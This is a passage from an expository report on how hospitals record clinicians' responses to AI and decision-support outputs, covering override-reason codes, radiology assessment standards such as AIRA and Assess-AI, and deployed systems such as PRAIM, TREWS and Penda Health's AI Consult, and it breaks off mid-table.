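Even if every record system sent feedback, the override reasons would be hard to compare. HL7 prescribes no standard list in version 2.0.1, and Wright and colleagues found that the reasons offered varied widely between sites for drug-interaction alerts alone. *Approaches to Standardizing Override Reasons for Patient-Centered Clinical Decision Support* (Boxwala, Correa and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from two American health systems, where one menu has "Inaccurate allergy" and the other has "Allergy is erroneous". These mean the same thing, but a computer that counts codes will treat them as different reasons.

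The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) funded an attempt to fix this. Its decision-support project, which ran from 2021 to 2025, produced a taxonomy of override reasons in 2024 and, in 2025, a report on how to put the taxonomy into software.

To build the taxonomy, Boxwala and colleagues collected reasons from 30 articles and from the organisations that sent in their own lists. All the articles on decision support concerned advice to clinicians, so the team also read seven articles on why patients don't follow medical advice. They sorted the reasons into draft categories and interviewed four specialists about them. Eight team members also tested the categories by sorting real override reasons into them. After revising the draft, the team interviewed six more people, including patient representatives, and tried the categories on free-text reasons from another study. They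 describe this validation as limited and mainly qualitative.

The taxonomy has six categories. They had 27 subcategories in 2024 and 28 in the 2025 report, which also suggests short wording for menus:

| Category | Examples of menu wording | What a cluster of such overrides might indicate |
|---|---|---|
| The advice doesn't apply to the patient | "Already performed", "Not indicated" | Missing data, or criteria that are too broad |
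| The advice came at the wrong time or to the wrong person | "Not my role", "Not enough time" | Poor timing or delivery |
| The user disputes the evidence | "Outdated evidence", "Disagree" | Advice that needs another look |
| The user is concerned about the outcome | "Risks outweigh benefits" | Risks that the software doesn't consider |
| The patient has other preferences or values | "Patient prefers alternative" | Little about the software's accuracy |
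| The advice isn't practical | "Unavailable locally", "Too expensive for patient" | Barriers to care |

The taxonomy partly makes up for the missing "unsure" outcome. One subcategory is for users who need more information, a test result or a consultation before they can act. If Dr A dismissed the card because she wanted another set of observations, the message could include that code along with "overridden", and a reviewer could distinguish her response from those of the physicians who had ruled out sepsis.

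Complaints about the software itself fit the 2024 taxonomy less well. One hospital's menu included "Clinical info/calculation incorrect", the reason that someone looking for a faulty AI model would want to find. The taxonomy puts it in the same subcategory as "Patient is not pregnant", because both mean that the patient doesn't qualify for the advice. A maker that received only the shared code couldn't tell a wrong calculation from an ordinary exception. Boxwala and colleagues say that the taxonomy isn't meant for analysing faults in an algorithm or its data. For AI outputs, it would be worth adding a separate code for suspected errors in the data or the score.

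### What the interviewees said

For the 2025 report, Boxwala and colleagues interviewed four people about the menu wording and three members of HL7's decision-support group about the technical standards. The first four wanted reasons that were short, specific and unambiguous. They also said the wording shouldn't insult or judge patients, who can increasingly read their own records and might see reasons intended for clinicians.

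A few interviewees speculated that clinicians choose reasons more carefully when they think somebody will review the answers and act on them. Clinicians who believe the answers disappear into a "black box" may pick the first item on the list. This speculation is consistent with what happened at the Saudi hospitals where clinicians typed "CCCC" to get past the window. Boxwala and colleagues suggest that hospitals stop asking for reasons they have no good use for, and tell clinicians what they do with the reasons they still collect.

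CDS Hooks transmits an override reason as a single code. The HL7 members were concerned about detail and preferred a format that joins the code to text. The screen could then show "Contraindication: gastrointestinal bleeding" while the code recorded only that the patient had a contraindication. According to Boxwala and colleagues, however, analysts would still receive just the general code. They could count contraindications across a hundred hospitals without learning that most involved bleeding. A separate code for every medical condition would solve that, but the list would become too long to maintain.

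### What shared codes would let hospitals compare

Suppose twenty hospitals use the same sepsis model. If "already performed" accounts for 40% of overrides in one hospital and 5% in the others, the first hospital's data on blood cultures may be reaching the model late. If "not indicated" is common in all twenty, the maker has reason to examine the model. Neither pattern would prove a fault, since the hospitals may treat different patients or display the card at different times. A hospital can't tell from its own log that its overrides are unusual, and the maker can't easily compare hospitals if each uses its own list of override reasons.

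HL7 has begun to turn the taxonomy into codes. Its *Non-Adherence Reason* (2025), part of a draft of CDS Hooks 3.0, lists 35 codes: the six categories, the 28 subcategories and one for patients who refuse without explanation. The draft doesn't use the list anywhere else, so a record system could follow the rest of the draft and keep its own list of reasons. As of the 2025 report, nobody had piloted the subcategories in real care.

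The draft definitions also need work. One AHRQ subcategory is for clinicians who have a good reason to go ahead with their own plan, such as a doctor who repeats a recent CT scan despite an alert because the patient has new symptoms. HL7's *Non-Adherence Reason Codes* (2025) keeps the subcategory's name but defines it as advice that is redundant because the recommended action is already indicated or ordered. One hospital could therefore use the code for doctors who rejected the advice, and another for doctors who had already followed it.

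## Radiology: marking AI findings as accepted, changed or rejected

A CDS Hooks message records how a clinician responded to one card, but AI software for radiology often produces several results for a single scan. A radiologist may agree with one result, correct another and dismiss a third. A hospital can ask the radiologist to mark each result as right or wrong, or it can have a computer compare the AI output with the signed report afterwards, which requires no extra work from the radiologist.

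AI Result Assessment for Imaging (AIRA), a technical standard, sets out how to store radiologists' own marks on AI results. Assess-AI, a registry run by the American College of Radiology (ACR), relies on comparing AI results with radiologists' reports. Explicit marks show what the radiologist thought of each result, but they take time to make. Using the reports avoids this extra work, but an omission from a report can be counted as a disagreement.

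### What happens to a mark that the radiologist dismisses

Hospitals keep scans in a digital archive, and AI software can add its results to the same archive. According to IHE's *AI Results*, these may be measurements, locations, outlines or statements such as "pneumothorax is present". The radiologist reads the scan and signs a report, which goes to the doctor who asked for it. It is less clear which of the AI's marks that doctor should see. *AIGI* (Kämmerer, 2025), a set of slides about AI in imaging, has a question mark at this point in its workflow diagram. A surgeon who opens the scan could find a circle around something that the radiologist had dismissed as a blood vessel and not mentioned in the report.

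*AI Result Assessment for Imaging (AIRA)* (2025) is meant to solve this problem. It comes from Integrating the Healthcare Enterprise (IHE), an organisation that writes detailed instructions for using existing health-data standards together. AIRA is intended to pass only the confirmed findings on to other clinicians and to give hospitals data for monitoring the software. IHE issued it for trial implementation in June 2025, so companies can build it into their products, but IHE may still change it.

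### Six possible judgements

The person or program that judges an AI result gives it one of six codes:

| Code | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Accepted | The assessor considers the result correct |
| Modified | The assessor has corrected the result |
| Rejected | The assessor considers the result incorrect |
| Added | The assessor has added a finding that the AI missed |
| Unable to assess | The assessor has examined the result and still can't tell whether it is correct |
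| Unassessed | Nobody has assessed the result |

For results that are accepted, modified or added, the assessor also records whether they matter clinically or are correct but useful only for quality analysis.

The code "unable to assess" lets a radiologist record uncertainty, which CDS Hooks has no code for. It also distinguishes a radiologist who looked and couldn't decide from one who never looked. If the software marks a 4 mm spot in a part of the lung blurred by the patient's breathing, a radiologist who could choose only "accepted" or "rejected" would have to claim more certainty than she has. But a reviewer can't tell from the code why she was uncertain or what would settle the matter.

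By default, software that follows AIRA omits results coded as uncertain, as well as rejected ones, from the set of findings that other clinicians see. The surgeon would then see no mark on the blurred spot, although the radiologist can still describe it in her report. IHE requires the software to offer a setting that keeps uncertain results visible, and a hospital that uses AI to look for cancer has good reason to turn it on.

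### Three nodules, step by step

Suppose the software marks three nodules (small round spots in the lung) on a patient's chest CT scan. The radiologist agrees with nodule A. She agrees that B is a nodule but measures it at 8 mm rather than the software's 5 mm. She rejects C because it is a blood vessel seen end-on.

Her workstation records these judgements in three steps. It first creates a new result object, a file in DICOM, the usual format for medical images. This file holds the confirmed findings, A as the software described it and B with the new measurement, and leaves out C.

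The workstation then creates a status object that lists all three judgements. The entries for A and B point to the new file, while the entry for C points to the old one, the only place where C still exists. The status object also records the radiologist's name, the time and the basis of the assessment, in this case review by a single human.

Finally, the workstation sends the archive a rejection note for the old file. The archive hides that file from ordinary clinical use but doesn't delete it, and a reviewer with special access can still open it.

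| Nodule | AI output | Judgement | What the surgeon sees | What a reviewer can retrieve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 mm | Accepted | 7 mm nodule | The original mark and the acceptance |
| B | 5 mm | Modified | 8 mm nodule | Both measurements |
| C | 6 mm | Rejected | No mark | The original mark and the rejection |

The new file also keeps the name and version of the AI software, if the software supplied them, so a reviewer can usually tell which version produced the result the radiologist rejected.

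With files of this type, the workstation replaces the old file even when the radiologist accepts every finding in it, because the new file has to show that a person has verified the findings. The old file then gets a note headed "Rejected for Quality Reasons". A count of these notes would therefore include many agreements, so reviewers need to use the status objects to measure disagreement.

The example also depends on how the AI software formats its output. If it sends a screenshot with three nodules circled, AIRA treats the whole picture as one result, and the radiologist can only accept or reject all three nodules together. The same happens if the software sends a list but leaves out each nodule's identifier, although the workstation may be able to add the identifiers before she starts.

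Even with identifiers, hospitals could code nodule B differently, because AIRA lets an assessor judge either a whole nodule or a single measurement of it. One hospital might record the nodule as modified, while another might record the nodule as accepted and its diameter as modified. Their totals would differ even though their radiologists had made the same correction.

### Turning the judgements into rates

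IHE suggests several rates that a hospital could calculate from the codes. The three nodules would give these figures:

| Measure | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence of correct results | accepted ÷ (accepted + modified) | 1 ÷ 2 = 50% |
| Prevalence of incorrect results | (rejected + modified + added) ÷ (accepted + modified) | 2 ÷ 2 = 100% |
| Positive predictive value | (accepted + modified) ÷ (accepted + modified + rejected) | 2 ÷ 3 = 67% |

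The software described one of the three nodules correctly, yet the "prevalence of incorrect results" is 100%. If the radiologist had added a fourth nodule that the software missed, it would be 150%. Both figures are this high because the denominator leaves out rejected and added findings. The "prevalence of correct results", by contrast, can overstate the software's accuracy. Software with ten accepted findings and ninety rejected ones would score 100%, because the formula leaves out rejections.

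IHE proposes watching these two rates over time as alarms, and a sudden rise in the second would still be a useful warning. But a hospital committee that read either rate as a share of the software's findings would be badly misled. Dividing by all the findings the radiologist judged would be safer. The committee would also have to decide how to treat corrections, because nodule B counts as an error in the second rate and as a true positive in the third. None of the three formulas includes results coded "unable to assess", so a model's rates would not look worse if it often left radiologists unsure.

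### What the codes leave out

AIRA has no severity grades for rejections, so a false nodule that could have led to a biopsy gets the same code as a harmless speck. This is less of a problem for corrections, since a reviewer can compare the old and new measurements. IHE lists severity grading as an open question, and says that grades might interest developers, regulators and hospital quality teams but would be of little use to imaging physicians.

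The status object also has no field for a reason, or for free-text comments like those that exposed faulty rules at Partners HealthCare. It shows that the radiologist rejected C, but not that she did so because she recognised it as a blood vessel. IHE expects the data to be good enough to set off an alarm about a high rejection rate, but not to explain it. The cause could be poor images, use on the wrong kind of patient, a change in the incoming data or badly trained users.

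IHE doesn't require anyone to check that the assessor is right. It leaves the assessment process to the hospital and warns that, without further checks, the judgements are of limited use for retraining AI models. If finding C was in fact a small cancer, the archive would hold a correct AI finding labelled as an error. IHE also doesn't specify what should happen when two assessors work at the same time and reach different conclusions.

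When a hospital uses AIRA to monitor performance, staff have to document every incorrect finding, and the rest can automatically become "accepted". If a radiologist is too busy to mark anything, the software would then appear to have made no errors. That could hide automation bias, because a finding she checked carefully would get the same code as one she never looked at. A hospital can avoid this by leaving unmarked findings "unassessed", but it would then have fewer judgements to analyse.

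Several people and programs may take part in an assessment, but IHE requires one named person to be responsible for the outcome, and that person's name applies to every finding in the new file. If a trainee accepts findings A and B, and a senior radiologist later corrects only B, the latest version would carry the senior radiologist's name for both. Software can also assess findings, but DICOM currently allows only a human to verify them, so a file from an automatic assessment keeps the label "unverified".

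This gives the radiologist a precise record of her disagreement. If C turns out to be cancer, the status object, archived with the scan, shows that she rejected that spot and when. AIRA records that she saw the mark and what she decided, but not her reasoning, which Sittig advises clinicians to document. That appears only if she writes it in the report, and she may not want to fill a report with descriptions of blood vessels that the AI wrongly marked as nodules. Researchers have used mock juries to study how jurors view a rejection.

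### Vendor testing in 2025 and 2026

IHE tests its specifications at events called Connectathons. According to an IHE presentation, engineers spend a week connecting their companies' products while neutral monitors evaluate the results. AIRA came out of a smaller event in Trieste in 2024, where 15 people from nine organisations worked with eight systems for four days. Kämmerer says the participants identified the need for a standard way to assess AI findings.

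AIRA was then a topic for the same group's next meeting, which IHE-Europe's *Plugathon for AI Interest Group for Imaging (AIGI)* (2025) dates to 25 and 26 June 2025, about two weeks after the standard came out. On 5 February 2026, IHE marked AIRA "Too New" in its status table for radiology standards and kept it in trial implementation. The same table lists 13 vendors that tested AI Results, the related standard for storing AI output, between 2022 and 2025, but gives no number for AIRA. Kämmerer's later slides, *IHE AI Profiles for Radiology and Integration into Radiology Reports* (2026), show where AIRA fits into the reporting workflow but include no test results.

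The case for AIRA therefore rests on its design. Even a successful Connectathon would show only that one company's archive can store the judgements another company's workstation sends, not that radiologists working through a list of sixty scans make those judgements carefully, or at all.

### How Assess-AI infers disagreement

Assess-AI avoids that problem by not asking radiologists for their judgement. Hospitals that join the registry install ACR's software, which collects details of the scan, the AI results, patient demographics and the text of the radiology report. ACR's *Assess-AI FAQs* lists fees from $1,500 to $12,500, depending on the number of radiologists and imaging locations.

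ACR's *Assess-AI Ingest Specification* (2024) requires each AI result to include the name of the finding, the software's maker, the model, its version and the date it ran. None of these fields is for a radiologist's opinion of the result, so a hospital that had already recorded "rejected" for nodule C could not use them to pass that on. ACR's software replaces the identifiers of patients, scans and physicians with codes that only the hospital can translate back, and it removes the patient details it detects in the report.

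The registry then works out whether the radiologist and the AI agreed. Suppose the software flags bleeding inside the skull on a head scan:

1. The hospital sends the AI result and the radiologist's final report. The registry takes only final reports, so it doesn't see earlier drafts.
2. ACR gives the report to a large language model with a question. Its sample prompt asks whether the radiologist reports intracranial haemorrhage and tells the model to answer "positive or negative".
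3. The registry compares the model's answer with the AI result. If both are positive or both negative, the case is concordant. Otherwise it is discordant.

ACR calls the language model's answer "surrogate ground truth" because no radiologist has labelled the report for this purpose. It acknowledges that language models can hallucinate and be overconfident, and says it tests its prompts and monitors the models' performance. The radiologist's opinion is also only a proxy for the patient's true condition, so a discordant case could mean that the AI or the radiologist was wrong, or that the language model misread the report.

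Hospitals receive concordance and discordance rates for each AI product and each type of finding. The monthly dashboard in ACR's *Assess-AI Report User Guide* (2025) plots a hospital's concordance rate against the national rate, with a 95% confidence interval around the national figure. If discordant cases increase, staff can download them, translate the codes back behind the hospital's own firewall and look for the cause. The national comparison is an advantage over AIRA, which gives a hospital only its own data. A hospital whose scanner settings make the software less accurate could see that the same product does better elsewhere.

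By 2026 the registry covered twelve uses of AI, including intracranial haemorrhage, blood clots in the lungs, collapsed lungs, neck fractures, breast density and bone age, according to ACR's *First Practice Parameter for Imaging AI* (2026). The same announcement presents new guidance from ACR and the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine that imaging practices should keep an inventory of their AI tools and versions, watch for declining performance and define rules for when to stop using a tool. The ACR descriptions of the registry cited here don't report how often radiologists and AI disagree, or whether the registry has helped a hospital find a faulty product.

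*A Multi-agent Large Language Model Framework to Automatically Assess Performance* (2025) also used radiology reports in this way, with nine language models reading the summary sections to grade an AI tool that looks for intracranial haemorrhage. The radiologists had seen the AI results while dictating but gave no direct feedback on them. The researchers left out reports that were ambiguous or incomplete about haemorrhage. This makes the grading cleaner but removes the cases where the radiologist was unsure, which may be the hardest for the AI. In *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues concluded from a feasibility study that a service tracking agreement between radiologists and AI, along with the quality of the incoming data, could work as an early warning system.

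### Reading a concordance rate

Software can have a high concordance rate and still be useless. If only 2% of scans show free air in the abdomen, software that never detects it will still match the radiologists' readings on 98% of scans. The hospital has to look separately at the scans where the radiologist reported the finding and those where the AI did. ACR's dashboard should help, because it lets users examine groups of cases as well as the overall rate.

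Errors by the language model matter most when real disagreement is rare. In a hypothetical hospital with 1,000 head scans, radiologists truly disagreed with the AI on 30, and the language model misreads 2% of reports. The model would turn about 19 of the 970 agreements into apparent disagreements and miss about one of the 30 real ones. The hospital would see about 48 discordant cases, roughly 40% of them mistakes by the language model. Staff could remove these mistakes by reading the 48 reports, which is a manageable number. A comparison of raw rates between hospitals would still include the mistakes, which might be more common where radiologists write in an unusual style.

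### Why an omitted finding need not mean disagreement

Radiologists write reports to answer a clinical question, so they don't list everything they can see. If the software marks a tiny calcified nodule that hasn't changed in five years, the radiologist may agree that it is there but leave it out because it makes no difference to the patient. AIRA has a code for a result that is correct but relevant only to quality analysis. IHE warns that findings marked as clinically relevant are of limited use on their own for performance statistics, because unmarked AI findings may also be correct. Software that has only the report has the same problem, because it can't tell whether the radiologist rejected a missing finding or left it out as unimportant.

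The report may also differ from the AI output for other reasons besides disagreement. The radiologist may have written "several small nodules" where the software listed seven. She may have described a nodule in words that the language model didn't recognise, or never opened the AI output. She may also have forgotten to mention a nodule, which is an error but not a disagreement.

*AI in Lung Nodules on Chest CT* looked at 650 consecutive chest scans that an AI tool had processed at Mass General Brigham, an American hospital group, and compared the nodules the tool marked with those in the signed reports. The 18 radiologists who wrote the reports had full access to the AI output. If the tool marked five nodules on a scan and the report described two, you couldn't tell from the report alone whether the radiologist had rejected the other three or thought them too small to mention.

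Agreement is just as hard to interpret. A radiologist's report and the AI output would agree whether she found a nodule herself or missed it until the software marked it. They would also agree if automation bias led her to report a nodule that isn't there, and the comparison would count this as a success for the software. AIRA has the same weakness, since she would have marked the false nodule "accepted". To measure the software's influence, a hospital would need to record the radiologist's opinion before she saw the AI output, which neither AIRA nor Assess-AI requires.

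The table compares what each approach would record. For Assess-AI, it assumes a question to the language model about whether the radiologist reports a lung nodule:

| What happened | AIRA | Comparison with the report |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist accepts A, remeasures B and rejects C | One accepted, one modified, one rejected | Concordant, because the report mentions a nodule |
| She agrees with the only AI nodule but leaves it out as harmless | Accepted, relevant only to quality analysis | Discordant |
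| She can't tell whether the only AI nodule is real and writes "possible nodule" | Unable to assess | Concordant or discordant, depending on how the language model reads "possible" |
| The AI finds nothing and she reports a nodule | Added | Discordant |
| She never opens the AI output but reports the same nodule | Unassessed, or accepted by default | Concordant |

In the row for A, B and C, the radiologist disagreed with two of the three AI results, but the comparison would record full agreement because the question is about the whole scan. A more detailed question would help. ACR's specification already lets software send the side and size of a collapsed lung as separate results, so a registry could in principle compare those too, provided that radiologists put them in their reports.

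Both approaches can catch findings that the AI missed, which a log of overridden alerts can't. The comparison is probably better at this in practice, because it requires nothing from the radiologist beyond her report, whereas AIRA needs a record that she added the finding.

The comparison will become harder to trust if AI also drafts the report. If a radiologist signed a draft with few changes, the registry would be comparing AI output with text that AI wrote. ACR is working on ways to monitor software that drafts reports, according to ACR's *The Long-Range Nature of Informatics*.

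### Combining the two

AIRA also allows for inferred judgements. Its status object has one code for an assessment made by automatic comparison with one person's report, and different codes for direct review by one person or by several. A reviewer can therefore distinguish "the radiologist rejected this nodule" from "the radiologist's report doesn't mention this nodule", if the hospital's software fills in the code correctly.

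That would let a hospital compare every scan with its report and ask radiologists to assess only the discordant ones. In the invented example of head scans, they would look at about 48 instead of 1,000. They could give each one proper attention and try to find out what went wrong, rather than just trying to finish a list. The hospital would still miss cases where the AI and the radiologist made the same mistake, so it would also need to include a random sample of concordant scans.

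The reviewing radiologist would often be judging a colleague. Assess-AI doesn't add a new statement by the original radiologist, but a hospital that investigates its discordant cases will produce a list of scans that a named colleague may have been wrong about, and in some of those cases the AI will have been right.

### Rules for discrepancies between people

Imaging departments already have rules for recording disagreement between staff. For many ultrasound scans, a sonographer takes the images and may write a preliminary report, and a physician signs the final one. The American Institute of Ultrasound in Medicine requires the final report to document any significant discrepancy between the two reports, according to *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* (Elnaeem, 2026). For example, if the sonographer reported no blood clot and the physician finds one,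 the final report has to mention the difference.

The word "significant" sets a threshold of severity, which AIRA lacks, so staff don't have to document that one of them measured a cyst at 21 mm and the other at 22 mm. The rule also puts the disagreement in the report for the next doctor to read, while AIRA hides a rejected finding from that doctor.

The rule covers reports, and an AI measurement on a screen isn't normally a report, so a physician who dismisses one would probably have nothing to document under the rule. If the sonographer had copied the measurement into the preliminary report, the rule would apply to a significant correction by the physician. But the final report would show a disagreement with the sonographer, and might not show that the measurement came from software. Elnaeem recommends that sonographers record when and how AI contributed to an examination, which would make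 the source clear.

Who signs the report also varies by country. In the United States, the interpreting physician usually signs the definitive report. In the United Kingdom, suitably trained sonographers can issue reports on their own authority, while some countries don't recognise reporting by sonographers. Elnaeem found no framework that transfers any responsibility for the report to software.

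A sonographer who works alone may not write a preliminary report, so there may be no discrepancy to record. Elnaeem advises sonographers to treat every automatic measurement as provisional, check that the software has placed its markers on the right anatomy and measure again by hand if in doubt. A careful sonographer may do this many times a day. Unless the ultrasound system saves the values she replaces, there is no record of her corrections, even if the software makes the same mistake on every patient.

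## Three deployed systems that recorded how clinicians answered a warning

AIRA and Assess-AI record whether a radiologist agreed with the software, but not whether the software changed her mind. Published studies of three other systems in everyday use report how clinicians responded and what happened to the patients. The systems are a breast-screening tool in Germany, a sepsis alert in American hospitals and a language model that checks clinicians' notes in Kenya. Each system required something different of clinicians, which affects what can be learned from its data.

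### Germany: a second look at scans first read as normal

In the German breast-screening programme, two radiologists independently read each woman's X-rays. If either finds the X-rays suspicious, they discuss them with a senior radiologist at a consensus conference and recall the woman for more tests if the suspicion remains. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covers 12 sites that added AI software from the German company Vara. The study, known as PRAIM, included 461,818 women between July 2021 and February 2023, and some of the research team were Vara staff.

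The software scores every scan. It tags the least suspicious ones, more than half, as "normal" in the radiologist's worklist. For the most suspicious 1.5%, it prepares a warning called the safety net. The radiologist first reads the scan without any marks on it. The warning appears only if she reports the scan as unsuspicious. It outlines the suspect region and prompts her to accept or reject the suggestion.

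The software therefore has a record of her opinion from before the warning. Her first reading isn't completely independent of the AI, since she can see that the scan lacks a "normal" tag. But about 40% of scans lack one, so she learns little from its absence.

At least one of the two radiologists used the AI software for 260,739 women. For this group, Eisemann and colleagues report the following:

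| Stage | Examinations | Share of the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Software triggered the safety net | 3,959 | 1.5% of all examinations |
| Radiologist saw the warning | 2,233 | 56% |
| Radiologist accepted it | 1,077 | 48% |
| Woman recalled for tests | 541 | 50% |
| Cancer found | 204 | 38% |

Most of the 1,726 warnings that stayed hidden were presumably for scans that the radiologist had already called suspicious. She and the software agreed in those cases, and she never had to click anything.

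The 204 cancers included 142 invasive cancers and 61 cases of ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form that may never become dangerous. Together, the 204 made up 12% of all cancers found in the AI group. Eisemann and colleagues write that radiologists would otherwise have missed them. That may be slightly too strong, because for 152,970 of the women only one radiologist used the AI software, and the other could have sent a scan to the consensus conference without any warning. The published counts don't separate such cases.

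### The 1,156 warnings that radiologists did not accept

Radiologists rejected slightly more than half of the warnings they saw, and nobody yet knows how many of the women in those cases had cancer. An accepted warning leads to a conference and perhaps a biopsy, which show within weeks or months whether the woman has cancer. If a radiologist rejects the warning and the other radiologist isn't suspicious, the woman is normally told that her scan was clear, and a cancer would come to light only through symptoms or at a later screening. Eisemann and colleagues planned to examine the rejected warnings after two to three years of follow-up, but don't appear to have published the results yet.

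*Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations* reports what a similar safety net would have flagged in past scans, which allows a rough guess at how many of PRAIM's rejected warnings were followed by a cancer diagnosis. Set to flag the most suspicious 2% of scans, the system picked out 265 of the 1,812 cancers that came to light between screenings. Radiologists had found no cancer on about 15,800 of the flagged scans, and 1.7% of those preceded such a cancer. The same share of PRAIM's 1,156 rejected warnings would be about 20 women. The true number could be lower, because PRAIM's radiologists had looked again with the region outlined, or higher, because the estimate leaves out cancers found at the next screening.

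Radiologists sometimes dismiss correct AI marks. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, the AI had flagged 13 of the 45 cancers that the second reader missed. This was a reading study with an unusually high share of cancers, so it can't be used to estimate the rate in ordinary screening.

Reading times suggest that PRAIM's radiologists took the warnings seriously. They spent a median of 99 seconds on safety-net scans, compared with 16 seconds on scans tagged "normal" and 30 seconds on scans with neither label. But the published times don't distinguish acceptances from rejections, and the study doesn't report why radiologists rejected a warning. If a woman later develops cancer in the outlined region, the log would show that the software marked it and that the radiologist rejected the warning, but not the radiologist's reason.

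PRAIM also captured cases where radiologists disagreed with a "normal" tag. In the AI group, 8,032 scans with this tag went to a consensus conference because a radiologist was suspicious, which led to 1,905 recalls and 20 cancer diagnoses. The researchers could find these disagreements by comparing the tag with the reading, so radiologists didn't have to press an override button. Some of the radiologists may have been using other software and never seen the tag, in which case they didn't know they were disagreeing with an AI.

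### How optional use distorted the German data

Radiologists could choose for each scan whether to use the AI software or their usual viewer. The "normal" tags were visible in the worklist, so some radiologists read all the tagged scans in the AI software and then read the rest in their usual viewer. They switched because consensus conferences ran more smoothly when everyone had marked the scans in the same program, and because the AI software at first could not enlarge all four images together.

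As a result, radiologists often read the scans most likely to trigger a warning in a program that couldn't show it. For another 3,140 women, the software triggered the safety net, but both radiologists used the ordinary viewer and didn't see the warning. The 48% acceptance rate therefore comes from radiologists who chose to use the AI on that scan, and colleagues who avoided it might have accepted fewer warnings. The rate also combines results from several versions of the software, because Vara updated the AI models three times during the study.

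The switching also made the two groups of women hard to compare, because the AI group had more of the easy scans. Eisemann and colleagues learned of this while they were still collecting data and replaced their original analysis with one that gave more weight to scans with a similar chance of ending up in either group. With this adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, a relative increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). Much of the reported benefit depends on the adjustment, since the unadjusted rates were 6.4 and 6.0. The adjustment seems reasonable, and a check with a placebo in place of the AI found almost no difference, as it should.

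### The TREWS sepsis alert and its evaluation page

The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS) is an older example from the Johns Hopkins hospitals in the United States, with its main results dating from 2022. Like the invented model on the surgical ward, it estimates the risk of sepsis from data in the patient's record. An alert directed the clinician to a page where she could confirm that the patient had sepsis or dismiss the alert.

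*Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* summarises two years of use of a sepsis warning system at five hospitals. The system screened 469,419 patient encounters and generated 31,591 alerts. Clinicians entered an evaluation for 89% of them, 53% within an hour and 73% within three hours, and confirmed sepsis in 38% of the alerts they evaluated. That is roughly 10,700 alerts with sepsis confirmed, 17,400 evaluated without confirmation and 3,500 never evaluated.

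This is far better for safety review than a list of dismissed pop-ups because it separates unanswered alerts from those a clinician considered and turned down, and it records the time of each answer. The hospital in the article couldn't compare TREWS with its previous sepsis alert because it had no records of the old alerts. Because of clinicians' feedback, the software was also changed to wait for a sign of organ dysfunction before alerting anyone.

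Still, a quick confirmation may come from a clinician who already suspected sepsis, and her entry would look like a success for the software.

### Why prompt answers went with lower mortality

That problem affects the best-known result about TREWS. According to *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine*, Adams and colleagues studied more than 590,000 encounters and found that hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on an alert within three hours than when nobody addressed it. *The Potential of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Prognosis of Sepsis* also reports that patients received antibiotics 1.85 hours sooner.

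The researchers compared patients whose alerts got a quick response with patients whose alerts got a slow response or none. The software had sent an alert for every patient in the comparison, so this figure is not the number of lives the alert saved. Clinicians also don't respond quickly at random, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

Suppose 1,000 patients with sepsis all trigger an alert. In 600 of them the infection is obvious, and 10% of those patients die. The other 400 have a confusing illness, and 20% die. Clinicians promptly confirm 80% of the obvious cases but only 30% of the confusing ones. Suppose also that the alert is useless, so that a prompt answer makes no difference to anyone's chance of survival. The results would be:

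| Type of case | Prompt confirmation | Late or no confirmation |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious | 480 patients, 48 deaths | 120 patients, 12 deaths |
| Confusing | 120 patients, 24 deaths | 280 patients, 56 deaths |
| All | 600 patients, 72 deaths (12%) | 400 patients, 68 deaths (17%) |

Mortality is five points lower with prompt confirmation, even though the alert had no effect. Staffing could produce the same difference, because a ward with enough nurses answers alerts sooner and also gives better care. Clinicians may also hurry to the patients who look closest to death, which would bias the comparison in the opposite direction and make prompt answers look worse than they are.

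Researchers can adjust for differences that appear in the record, such as age or blood pressure, but they can't easily adjust for how puzzling a patient looked at the bedside or how many other emergencies the physician had that night. TREWS may still have helped, plausibly through earlier antibiotics, but measuring the alert's effect requires a comparison with similar patients whose clinicians had no alert.

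### What later research on sepsis alerts recorded

Few studies of sepsis models have made that comparison. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* reviewed 11 studies, only three of which looked at clinical outcomes. One was a randomised trial at a single centre in Thailand, where 68% of sepsis patients received antibiotics within an hour with an AI alert and about 60% without it. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* pooled 18 studies and found that the risk of death was 19% lower with an alert system. Comparing care with and without alerts avoids the problem of comparing quick and slow clinicians, but it doesn't show what clinicians did with each alert.

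The Epic Sepsis Model, made by a large American supplier of record systems, got far fewer responses than TREWS. Staff at one major health system acknowledged only 13% of its alerts in 2023, according to *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, which attributes this as much to alert fatigue and workload as to the model's failings. The 13% isn't strictly comparable with the 89% for TREWS, because acknowledging an alert isn't the same as evaluating it. An outside validation had found that only 12% of the Epic model's alerts were correct. Ignoring most of them may have been sensible, but it left reviewers with very few recorded responses to examine.

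The same article reports that the Epic model identified high-risk patients in 87% of cases, but in only 53% when it used only data from before doctors ordered a blood culture. Its predictions relied partly on signs that a doctor was already worried. This makes even the acknowledged alerts hard to interpret, because a clinician who accepts one may be agreeing with her own earlier suspicion.

### Kenya: green, yellow and red

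Penda Health runs 16 primary-care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a year's supervised internship. In February 2024 Penda introduced AI Consult, which gave advice on a visit when the clinician clicked a button. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports that clinicians used it in only about 60% of visits and often didn't act on correct advice.

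The version that Penda launched in January 2025 runs without a request. Whenever the clinician finishes a section of the notes, the record system sends the text so far to GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI. The model returns a colour, an explanation and a suggested action:

| Colour | What appears | What the clinician has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Green | A check mark | Nothing |
| Yellow | A ringing bell | Nothing, but she can open the advice |
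| Red | A pop-up | View and acknowledge it before continuing |

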